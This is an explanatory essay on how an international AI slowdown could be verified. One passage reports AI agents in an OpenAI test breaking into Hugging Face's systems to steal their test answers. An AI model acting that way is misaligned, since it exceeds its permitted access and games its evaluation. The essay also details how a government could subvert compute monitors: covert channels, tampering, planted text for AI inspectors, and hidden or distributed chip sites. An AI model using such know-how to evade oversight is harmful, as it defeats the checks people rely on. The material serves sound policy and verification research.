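# Must compute monitoring withstand a determined government before an international AI slowdown can begin?

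## What is the dispute about?

An international AI slowdown is an agreement between governments to limit how fast the most capable ("frontier") AI systems improve. The limit can be mild, which people in 2026 tend to call "pacing", or a full stop, called a pause. Proposals usually begin with the United States and China because they hold most of the computing power that frontier systems need. The United States has roughly 75 percent of the world's total, China roughly 15 percent, and the European Union about 5 percent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

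Two governments that agreed to slow down AI development would not take each other's word for it, so any agreement needs some way of checking. The dispute is about how good the checks must be before the agreement can start. Sceptics point out that a government has far more means of deceiving a monitor than a company has, and conclude that a deal must wait until engineers have built monitoring that even a government cannot defeat. Their critics reply that countries have made arms agreements with imperfect checks before and could do so again.

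### Chips, training and inference

In AI, "compute" means processing capacity. Developers build an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data on specialised chips, which they install by the thousand in data centres. Progress also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, but chips are easier to inspect because they are physical objects, use a great deal of electricity and come from very few firms. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein names Nvidia, AMD and Intel as the market's leaders and the Taiwanese company TSMC as the dominant manufacturer.

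A count of chips is useful because it puts a ceiling on what their owner can build:

total computation = number of chips × calculations per second per chip × share of that speed reached in practice × seconds of running time

A monitor who knows how many chips a country has can work out the largest computing job the country could finish in a given time. For example, ten thousand chips that can each do 10^15 calculations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 calculations. An agreement can then set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which the parties must declare a project, open it to monitoring or give it up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal for a deal led by the United States and China, limits AI development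 in this way and relies on chip tracking to check compliance.

The count doesn't show what the chips are used for, though. Companies use AI chips both for training, which builds or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. A slowdown would mainly restrict training. As Rodriguez notes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow, and people could go on using ChatGPT exactly as they do now. But most AI chips can do both jobs, and a column in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, observes that a data centre training a new model looks, from outside, just like one answering questions about recipes. To tell the two apart, a monitor has to learn something about what the chips are doing, which their owners want to keep secret.

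Automated AI research makes training and inference even harder to separate. When a company sets AI agents to write code and run experiments for the next model, the agents run on inference. A rule against such research has to distinguish inference used for AI research from inference used for other purposes, and a monitor who can only recognise training will miss some of the work it prohibits.

Monitoring is collecting evidence about what a party is doing with its chips and laboratories, such as sales records, power readings, computer logs and satellite photographs. Verification is judging from all that evidence whether the party is keeping the agreement. A power meter may work perfectly and still leave that judgement open, since training and inference can both run a site at full load. Several kinds of weak evidence can support a firm judgement if they agree, and a government that fools one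 device may not fool the people who compare its readings with everything else. Proof that a particular monitor can be beaten therefore does not by itself prove that the agreement cannot be verified, though much of the argument over slowdowns treats it as if it did.

### How the question became practical in 2026

For years, mainly specialists discussed this subject. It became a practical concern when the companies building frontier AI began to expect that AI would soon do most of the work of building its successors, a process they call recursive self-improvement. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic described that prospect in *When AI builds itself* and wrote that the world should have the option to slow down or pause. In early July, Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a report that called for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". Then,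 in a testing accident at OpenAI, AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to their own cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own internal testing.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers that day. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August, and the total was close to 1,400 by mid-September. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. The signers asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace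 the frontier of automated AI development".

The signers asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter commentary that reprints the full text, thezvi treats this distinction as the main reason so many people could sign. The signers reasoned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world currently lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. One signer, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, added that the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination" should be built now even if nobody ever uses it.

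The letter leaves open what the tools would have to check. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, found the word "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion between two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, Anton Leicht lists several possibilities: a limit on what models can do, a rule about how companies allocate computing power, or a rule about how they split resources between running current models and developing new ones. The choice affects verification because checking a rule about the size of training runs requires much less intrusive evidence than checking a rule about what researchers work on.

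The letter also leaves open how good the tools would have to be. On 5 August, eight days after the letter, the online magazine AI Frontiers published an article on that question by two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) set out the sceptics' argument and reject it. They argue that the two countries could begin with existing means, by placing human inspectors inside each other's AI companies.

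### The objection, premise by premise

As Choussat and Khoja report it, the sceptics' case takes up a single paragraph. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The United States and China will accept only monitoring that protects their secrets.
2. Monitoring of that kind cannot yet withstand a government that is determined to defeat it.
3. An agreement needs monitoring that a government cannot defeat.

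Therefore an agreement must wait, perhaps for years, until research has produced such monitoring.

The secrets in the first premise include the training data, the code and the model itself, which is a file of numbers that a thief could copy and run. A government may also be using some of its chips for military or intelligence work. Engineers are therefore developing methods, called privacy-preserving verification, that are meant to show that a party is keeping a rule without revealing its model, data or code.

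The second premise is about who might try to cheat. A company would have to fool the monitor while staying out of trouble with its own government. A government controls the site where the monitoring equipment is installed, can give orders to the staff, and can use its laboratories and intelligence services to defeat the monitoring. It might tamper with the hardware or feed the monitor false information about what the chips are doing. This is usually called state-level subversion, and a device's resistance to ordinary criminals does not show how well it would resist a government.

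The argument is valid. If states will accept only one family of methods, no method in that family is strong enough today, and nothing weaker will do, then there can be no agreement today. The three premises don't support the word "years" in the conclusion, because that depends on how fast the research goes. The argument needs all three premises, so a critic has to refute only one.

Choussat and Khoja dispute the first premise. They argue that AI companies already leak information through staff who change employers, published research and espionage, so a country that admitted foreign inspectors would give up less than it seems. Others dispute the second premise, including the engineers' newsletter amodo. Its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* agrees with the sceptics that the two countries need verification technology, but holds that rules on AI development can be verified.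 That is a more modest claim than that today's devices would survive an attack by a state. The blog Continuations disputes the third premise. It calls verification "the obvious objection" to a slowdown and answers that the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other either.

People tend to leave out the third premise. In Choussat and Khoja's version, the sceptics observe that the technology is not yet robust and conclude that a slowdown may have to wait for it, without explaining why a slowdown would need technology that robust. Oddly, Choussat and Khoja make little of this gap. They write that tools immune to state adversaries "would be nice" but are no prerequisite, which sounds like a denial of premise 3. But they then argue that human inspectors could verify limits "robustly" and make secret training runs extremely difficult. This replaces one demanding method with another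 and barely challenges the demand for robustness. If their inspectors turned out to be easier to fool than they expect, they would need a further argument that fallible checking is good enough.

### Good enough for what?

That further argument depends on what the monitoring is for, and at least three standards are in play.

The first is immunity to subversion, which means that nothing the monitored government could do would hide a forbidden activity. Premise 3 requires this.

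Deterring a government from cheating is a less demanding standard. Monitoring must make discovery likely enough, and the consequences of discovery must be bad enough, that the government does better by keeping the agreement. Monitoring can meet this standard even if the government might well get away with cheating some of the time.

Monitoring gives adequate warning if evidence of a violation reaches the other side before the cheater's lead becomes irreversible.

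Immunity depends only on the monitoring. Deterrence depends just as much on the government being watched. The same inspectors and devices might restrain a government that fears sanctions but not one that thinks a lead in AI is worth any penalty. Warning depends on how fast AI is advancing, so a system that was quick enough one year may be too slow the next.

A monitoring system can also deter violations without giving useful warning of them. Suppose a system uncovers every violation, but only three years afterwards. If the penalties are heavy, it may deter quite well, but it is worthless as a warning if a one-year head start is decisive. Another system might miss every small violation but reliably detect, within a month, any project large enough to upset the balance between the two countries. A state could get away with small violations every week, but the system would still warn the other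 side of the large project it fears most.

The objection looks weaker once immunity and deterrence are treated as separate standards. Premise 2 is about immunity, so it supports the conclusion only if an agreement needs immunity. A sceptic who adopts the more plausible view that an agreement needs deterrence must also replace premise 2 with the claim that today's methods could not even deter. That claim may be true, but evidence that a state could defeat a certain device with enough effort does not establish it.

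Favaro and Clark distinguish verifying that others have stopped from detecting that they have not, and call detectability the lower standard. They think even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies that governments have tried to control. Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, the chips and data they need have many innocent uses, and whoever carries on in secret while the others pause could take the lead. If they are right about concealment, the sceptic can still object to an agreement that requires monitoring only to give warning, not to be immune to evasion, because the warning might never come. I think this is the more serious form of the objection, and whether it succeeds depends on facts about chips and inspectors, which a definition cannot settle.

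### Who holds the objection?

Choussat and Khoja name none of the sceptics they answer. They say only that some of them are groups that favour a slowdown themselves.

Of the people on record, Favaro and Clark come closest to saying that monitoring must withstand a determined government before a slowdown can begin. They want systems that would let developers verify that others around the world had stopped or slowed, and that no bad actor could use a coordinated slowdown "to jump ahead in secret". Read literally, this requires monitoring that even a determined government could not evade. They also put the systems before the slowdown, writing that if such systems existed, Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause, provided that the other leading developers verifiably did the same. But they do not say that a slowdown must wait for these systems. They note that earlier arms control regimes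 took decades to build, add that "we don't have that long", and promise to work on the problem.

Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, is blunter. In an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Harris imagines an American president who must make sure that China stops, and says that "we do not have the verification technology that allows us to confidently do that". This is premise 2, and "confidently" hints at premise 3. But Harris expects the two presidents to negotiate anyway, after some AI disaster with a death toll, and wants the tools ready by then. (Harris does call a formal treaty a non-starter, for the unrelated reason that the US Senate would have to ratify it.)

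Others take a milder position. Scott Singer, the second Carnegie analyst, calls verification tools essential and the science behind them "nascent", and concludes that governments should invest in that science. Goldstein thinks a pause would be infeasible without physical monitoring of the chip supply chain, but that leaves largely open how well the monitoring must resist a state. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei puts coordination with authoritarian governments last of three steps and says it should take "seriously the challenges of verifying compliance", though he allows that the steps need not come strictly in order.

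A journalist used the strongest wording, reporting in SiliconANGLE's coverage of Anthropic's June essay that any pause without an "ironclad verification regime" would risk letting rival nations ignore it and take the lead. The full argument, which has three premises and concludes that an agreement must wait for years, has few named defenders, and none of the people above makes all of it. They agree that a slowdown must be verifiable, but they mostly do not say how verifiable. A reader who assumes they mean verification that could withstand any government will arrive at the strong objection, even though none of them has argued for it.

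The two governments have objected on other grounds. After Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Trustworthy monitoring might ease Trump's worry about losing the lead, but it would not address Beijing's suspicion that a slowdown is a plan to contain China.

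## How far can technical monitoring of declared data centres be trusted against a government?

Premise 2 holds that monitoring which protects secrets cannot yet withstand a government that is determined to defeat it. The fairest place to test this is a declared data centre, where a government has admitted that its chips exist and has let the other side install equipment. (A government might also own chips that it has not declared, and no device inside a known building will find those.)

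At a declared data centre, the host government owns the chips and may want to run forbidden work on them. The monitoring government wants to catch that work, but may also want to steal the host's models. The monitor must therefore be able to trust the equipment's readings, and the host must be sure that no other information leaves the building.

### Why a government is a harder opponent than a company

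Computer security normally relies on some party the customer can trust. A bank that rents servers, for example, may distrust the data centre's operator but trust the chipmaker. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider a worse situation, in which the chip designer, the factory, the cloud provider and the user all work together on their government's orders. Several of the security experts they interviewed said they usually plan for different threats. Inspectors could hardly rely on the inspected country's chipmaker, whether that is Huawei for American inspectors or Nvidia for Chinese ones.

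The host government controls the site and its staff, and it also has plenty of time. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a government could secretly practise attacks on copies of the monitoring equipment and use only the successful ones at the real site. A company that tried this would risk a supplier or employee going to the police, but a government can compel both to cooperate. The government would look for familiar weaknesses that let it steal keys, tamper with hardware, fake workloads or falsify locations.

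Most attackers can fail and try again, but a host government that wants to break an agreement while appearing to keep it has to avoid detection every time. Cankaya relies on this disadvantage. The MIRI design gives the monitor many chances to catch cheating, and does not try to make cheating physically impossible.

### Five ways to watch declared chips

Metering a site's electricity reveals the least, because the models, data and code stay secret. Sensors on the power supply show roughly how hard the chips are working, and the monitor compares that with the work the host has declared. Baker and colleagues list three warning signs: declared jobs seem to take longer than they should, the chips draw more power than the jobs need, or the detailed pattern of the readings looks wrong. Both sides have to trust the sensor, but the method's weak point is that the monitor needs a good estimate of how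 much power the declared work should use. At a site with 100,000 chips, a comparison accurate to within 5 percent cannot rule out that 5,000 chips are doing something else. Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips running for several months as large-scale use, so the margin of error could hide the kind of project the monitor is looking for.

Attestation is far more precise, because the evidence comes from the chip itself. Each chip uses a secret key to sign a statement of which software it ran. With a related feature, confidential computing, the chip can run an agreed test on the host's model without showing the model to anyone. But both sides must trust the chip, including its design, manufacture and key. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks confidential computing is probably good enough to begin with for commercial models. But Harack adds that industry did not design it to resist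 great powers, and that it might be "foolhardy" to bet that a serious attempt by the United States or China to break it would fail.

Past failures of chip security support caution. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such products from Intel and AMD. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

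That is one reason for putting the monitoring equipment outside the chip. Network taps sit on the data cables and record what goes into and out of a group of chips. The technology is ordinary, and the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 such devices to monitor its trading network in Frankfurt. To protect the host's secrets, a tap can send the monitor only a hash of the traffic, a short string of digits computed from it. Anyone who has the data can recompute the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data or, in practice, find different data with the same hash. Both sides must trust the tap, and the monitor must be sure that no other cable or radio link leads out. Taps between individual chips would show the most, but Baker and colleagues expect manufacturers would have to redesign proprietary hardware to make room for them.

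A meter reading or a hash cannot prove that the host's account of its work is true, so the monitor can repeat some of the work to check. The host declares which model turned which inputs into which outputs, and the monitor picks a few of these claims at random, runs the computation again and compares the results. This requires the model and the data, so the host will allow it only on computers that it can seal off from the outside world, and the monitor has to trust those computers to give a true result. Re-running declared jobs also does not reveal undeclared ones. If the host runs ten jobs and declares nine, all nine will pass, so the monitor also needs a meter or a tap to show that the declared jobs account for everything the chips did.

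AI inspectors are meant for questions that arithmetic cannot settle, such as whether a piece of inference served AI research. An AI system could read the host's code and logs and give a one-word verdict (true, false, unsure or error, in one protocol that Cankaya cites), after which the host would wipe the AI's memory. The host must trust that the wipe is complete, and the monitor must trust the inspector's judgement even though the host supplies what it reads and might plant text to mislead it. Cankaya proposes checking the wipe by filling the entire memory with random data, then demanding randomly chosen pieces of it back. A machine that returns them promptly has no room left for anything else. For a pod, a group of a few hundred chips, this would take tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the disks.

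### One design from start to finish

The MIRI design combines taps, re-running and AI inspectors. Cankaya intends it for existing data centres and wants it to take weeks or months to install and to cost less than 10 percent (ideally less than 1 percent) as much as the hardware it monitors.

1. The question enters a pod through a monitored cable. A tap on the cable hashes everything that passes in either direction, without sorting questions and answers from other traffic.
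2. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that a splitter divides in two, so that the host and the monitor receive the same signal. The host computes the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap sent nothing else. Both sides store them. From now on the host cannot change its story, because altered records would no longer match.
3. The host keeps the full traffic on site and writes a list of which stretch of it belonged to which job.
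4. Days or months later, the monitor picks some of the hashes at random. The host must feed the matching records into an isolated room inside its own data centre.
5. The room contains at least three sets of computers: one that the host trusts, one that the monitor trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each set checks the records against the hashes, runs the model again on the same question and compares the answers.
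6. Each set then checks the job against the agreement. Was it training or inference? Was the model an approved one, and was the use allowed? An AI inspector could help with the last question.
7. If the sets of computers agree, a short message goes to both governments. When nothing is wrong, it need contain only the hashes that the monitor asked about.

A host fails outright if it cannot produce records that match a hash. If the re-run gives a different answer, either the host lied or something malfunctioned, and the two sides have to find out which. If the sets of computers give different results, no result leaves the room and an investigation begins.

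Cankaya uses several sets of computers because nobody knows how to make a complex chip that two rival governments would both trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip in a way that even an electron microscope can hardly detect. Nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple devices. In the MIRI design, both governments have to trust something even simpler, a fibre splitter, which can be two strands of glass fused together that either side can examine under a microscope.

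Re-running a modern AI model takes powerful chips, though, and the monitor may not be able to trust even its own chips. Cankaya proposes giving the powerful chip only the inputs and withholding the host's claimed answer, so that a sabotaged chip cannot fake a matching one. A small, simple computer then compares the two answers.

### What random checks can and cannot catch

The monitor re-runs only a tiny part of the work, so it is fair to ask how much that proves. If a fraction *p* of the host's records are false and the monitor checks *n* of them at random, then

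chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so a larger data centre does not need more checks. Cankaya gives these values:

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

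In a centre with 200,000 chips, 0.1 percent of the work is about what 200 chips can do, very little by the standards of frontier training. A monitor who could run only 300 checks a day would have about a one in four chance of catching a violation of that size on any given day, but would almost certainly catch it within a month if it continued.

All this assumes that a check on a false record always exposes it. If it does so only one time in ten, the monitor needs ten times as many checks, or about 30,000 instead of 3,000, which is still feasible. Extra checks reduce the chance of missing a false record through bad luck, but they don't help if the government has found a reliable way to make false records pass or to run work that never reaches the tap. A government's laboratories would be looking for such a method.

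The isolated room is the part of the design that most worries the host, because equipment the monitor trusts would handle the host's secrets there. Cankaya suggests zero-knowledge proofs as a possible replacement. With these, the host proves mathematically that a computation took place as claimed, without revealing the model or the data. Such proofs are slow, and one for a single pass through a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, took a graphics chip 803 seconds. But the monitor needs only a sample, so Cankaya calculates that 100 chips out of 200,000 could produce enough proofs in a day to show, with 95 percent confidence, that no more than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules. A model a hundred times larger would need about 1,000 chips. Current proofs do not reproduce the exact rounding errors of AI chips, which Cankaya describes as an open problem.

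A bigger gap for a slowdown is that the design is more complete for inference than for training. For inference, a pod of a few hundred chips can work as a closed unit, but a large training run spreads over many pods that exchange enormous amounts of data. To cover such a run, the monitor would have to enclose a much larger area, perhaps the whole cluster, or tap the fast internal links. Engineers are still finding out whether they can do either cheaply.

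The design also requires people to watch who enters the building, inspect random samples of the equipment and look for hidden transmitters. Cankaya doubts that unguarded hardware will soon be tamper-proof against a highly capable state. A host that accepted the system would keep its data private but would still have to let foreigners, or people whom foreigners trust, into its data centres.

### A gateway with no shared processor

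Hashes are useful only if they cover all outgoing data. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a more elaborate tap for this purpose, the Secure Gateway Device. Its basic form would sit between a whole data centre and the outside world, whereas the MIRI draft puts taps around individual pods.

The gateway also alters the traffic, because a host could hide messages in the address labels of data packets or in the time gaps between packets. It overwrites the free parts of each label with random numbers and sends the packets on at fixed times. Either side could send a message through the random numbers if it chose them alone, so each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. Both sides then check the output through glass splitters. No processor in the gateway has to be trusted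 by both governments, although both still depend on the splitters and on the guards around the building.

Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that when a re-run has to tolerate small differences in a model's answers, those differences can carry a hidden signal. For a centre with 200,000 chips working at full capacity, they put the worst case at about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The remedy is to make the re-run exact, so that there are no differences to tolerate. The MIRI draft plans for this by having the host log details such as how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay on a model with 4 billion parameters, which is much smaller than a frontier system.

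Even a perfect gateway would only keep results inside the centre, not prevent forbidden work there. This matters more for secret research than for a secret training run. Training produces a huge file that the host could not take away, while the result of an experiment may be as short as "the second method works better". Cankaya and colleagues consider the remaining danger to be hidden work combined with a very small outgoing signal. They estimate that apparent breakdowns alone could carry about a thousand bits a day. To detect the hidden work, a monitor would need evidence from inside the centre, such as data from taps on the internal network.

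The two designs share a lead author and many assumptions, so the gateway is best read as a more detailed component for the MIRI system, and it gives little independent evidence that the system would work.

### Do six layers fail separately?

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters (with declared computations re-run to check them), whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence gathering. A government that defeated one layer would still have to get past the other five.

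They call the layers "largely independent", and the chance of detecting a violation depends heavily on whether that is true. Suppose each layer has a 50% chance of catching a given violation. If the layers fail independently, all six will miss it in one case in 64. If the three technical layers always fail together, and so do the three that depend on people, all six will miss it in one case in four.

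Some monitoring methods seem likely to fail together. Taps and sensors sit in the same buildings, behind the same guards, and both may send their data to the same trusted computers for analysis. A host government could also weaken whistleblowing, interviews and espionage at once by giving the secret work to a small, loyal team and keeping that team under surveillance.

The case for independence is stronger between technical and human layers. Tampering with chips takes engineers, who could reveal it, so an attack on a technical layer creates new witnesses for the human layers. AI development also involves many people. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini each name between 85 and 712 core contributors. Baker and colleagues expect the protection from potential witnesses to shrink as AI takes over more of the research. Six layers are probably worth somewhere between two and six fully independent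 ones, but nobody has measured where in that range they fall.

Extra layers also help only with the tasks they cover. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: checking that declared work is what the host says it is, that it obeys the rules, that declared chips do nothing else, and that no large undeclared sites exist. A government trying to cheat would sensibly exploit whichever task the monitor does worst, so excellent taps at every declared site would add little if the monitor had no good way of finding undeclared ones.

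### How mature is the technology?

Baker and colleagues, who want verification to succeed, believe that states could eventually verify an agreement with confidence. But they write that the technical layers will "likely be circumventable" until research makes substantial progress, which is premise 2.

The research effort is very small. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, IFP's report on the employees' letter, that "by some optimistic measures" barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI, and that none of the technologies is mature. Funding has also been short. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants during 2024 for one of the leading hardware approaches, while IFP reports that a single rack of the most advanced AI computers can cost more than $3 million.

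The working trials so far have been between parties who wanted them to succeed. Harack describes one in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a piece of code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini model with questions that Google could not see, while the model's weights stayed hidden from AVERI. The trial used hardware attestation, but MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Google remained part of the chain of trust. Trusting the inspected party may be acceptable when a company submits to an audit, but between hostile states the equipment is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

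Most trials of monitoring against someone trying to cheat are still proposals. IFP wants a competition in which each team receives a small cluster of AI chips, signs mock agreements with the other teams, and can win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or proving that another team broke one. It also suggests that a new public-private consortium build a fully verifiable data centre and let US intelligence agencies look for ways around the monitoring. Cankaya hopes that critics will find the faults in the MIRI design on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. The Secure Gateway Device exists as a specification and a software simulation, and its designers say that experts need to try to break both the device and the wider scheme.

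So premise 2 is right about the present, but the evidence for it is uneven. Chip attestation has repeatedly failed, sometimes against attackers much weaker than a state. Taps and re-running have barely been tested, because nobody has yet built a complete system for a government to attack. That is a good reason not to stake a country's security on them, but it doesn't show that they would fail.

It is harder to say how long the gap will last. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. Harack expects a complete and robust set of tools to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, still judged the tools unready for use in a survey dated 1 December 2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*. Physical inspection is further along. *Hardware-Level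 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable today, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

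## Could a government hide enough chips to matter?

A government that wanted to cheat could leave some chips off its list and do the forbidden work on those, where the taps and meters at its declared sites couldn't detect it.

### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that monitors must control any group of chips powerful enough to break the agreement. They divide this job into three sub-problems:

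- **Preventing escape:** no monitored site does forbidden work.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition:** every new chip goes to a monitored site.
- **Detecting hidden capacity:** monitors find the existing chips that nobody declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight published proposals under these headings and found much more attention to escape than to acquisition or detection. They then asked how each sub-problem changes as violations require less computation.

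Preventing escape becomes more expensive but no harder in principle. If inspectors cannot work out what a site's chips are doing, they can cut the power, which works as well on a hundred chips as on a hundred thousand. Tracking new chips also still works, however few a cheater needs, because every chip starts in one of a few known factories. But detection gets harder, because searchers rely on traces such as a large building, heavy electricity use, staff and paperwork. A smaller site leaves fainter traces and resembles many more innocent buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection will fail first, and that monitors would then see only the chips that governments chose to show them.

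Their confidence about escape assumes a drastic regime in which inspectors have continuous physical access and can shut a site down. They also leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Neither gap much weakens the argument about detection, which depends mainly on small sites being harder to find than big ones.

### What sales records show

Searchers would probably begin with sales records, which are surprisingly good. The research organisation Epoch AI uses them in *AI Chip Owners* to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a Google chip that does 2.3 times as many operations a second counts as 2.3.

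Koopmanschap and Barten take their world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips from Epoch AI. The figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than chips, since Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's total at around 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the company that owns them. It attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller companies and some unknown.

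Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch has placed only about 15 percent of the total, or 3 million chips, in particular facilities, though it looked only for large facilities and used only public sources.

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is more reliable for smugglers than for governments, because a government can order a company to hand over chips it bought openly. A chip with a known owner may therefore still end up at a hidden site.

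Against a government, the records are more useful as the basis for an audit. Inspectors who know that a company bought 200,000 chips can ask to see all of them. In China they would have less information to work from, because Epoch's public figures put all Chinese buyers into a single category.

### What satellites can see

Searchers can also look for the buildings. AI chips turn their electricity into heat, and a large data centre needs conspicuous equipment to get rid of it. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is roughly what 10,000 H100s need. That many chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, but the cooling towers look out of place because only 3 percent of small and medium-sized commercial buildings in the United States have one.

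The table applies the formula for total computation from the first section to the smaller sites they describe. It again assumes that each chip can do 10^15 calculations a second and runs at 40 percent of full speed.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to perform 10^25 calculations | Time to perform 10^27 calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusual for the building's size | 29 days | 8 years |
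| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years | 790 years |

How much the 10-megawatt detection limit matters depends on the size of training run an agreement bans. Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above a set size outright, with thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 calculations. A site that satellites can barely detect would need eight years to break a ban at 10^27, but only a month to break one at 10^25. Satellites may therefore be adequate for an agreement with a high threshold but close to useless for one with a low threshold.

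The evidence for the 10-megawatt detection limit is thin. It comes from a single classifier of satellite images, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. As Koopmanschap and Barten say, this shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but not that it is impossible below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better than this classifier.

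However, newer chips make computing easier to hide. Satellites detect cooling equipment, so whether they can spot a site depends on how much power it uses, and more efficient chips do more computing with the same power. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous one, according to Epoch AI's report on Huawei. A 10-megawatt site full of these chips would have much more computing capacity than the table shows.

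Electricity records are of limited help in finding hidden chips. A data center that draws 10 megawatts day and night stands out in a utility's records, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. One that draws 1 megawatt looks similar to a large hospital or cold-storage warehouse. The records can shorten a list of suspect buildings, and they work best together with satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of power.

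### When the government is trying to hide

A government that breaks an agreement would hide its site on purpose, which none of these limits take into account. Each physical method depends on a sign that a determined owner can weaken. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They add that this range is very uncertain because the true limit depends on what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining all their methods.

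Some of those methods do not depend on how the building looks. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips, so the suppliers' documents could reveal a hidden site. They also suggest using inspections to follow up on suspicious images or news reports. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute that work without the other side's help.

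A government could also spread its hidden chips over many small sites and have them train one model over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulates this strategy and exposes a gap in the institute's own draft agreement, which required parties to register clusters according to their computing speed. Adding a limit on memory nearly doubles the cost of evasion and requires five times as many sites.

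MIRI now estimates that a frontier-scale project of this kind would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and thinks one of them would very probably give the project away. This argument is persuasive for a private conspiracy and somewhat less so for a state, which has soldiers and secrecy laws, though tens of thousands of sites would be a lot for even an army to hide. The estimate relies on a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to a scale nobody has tried, so the number of sites could change as distributed training improves.

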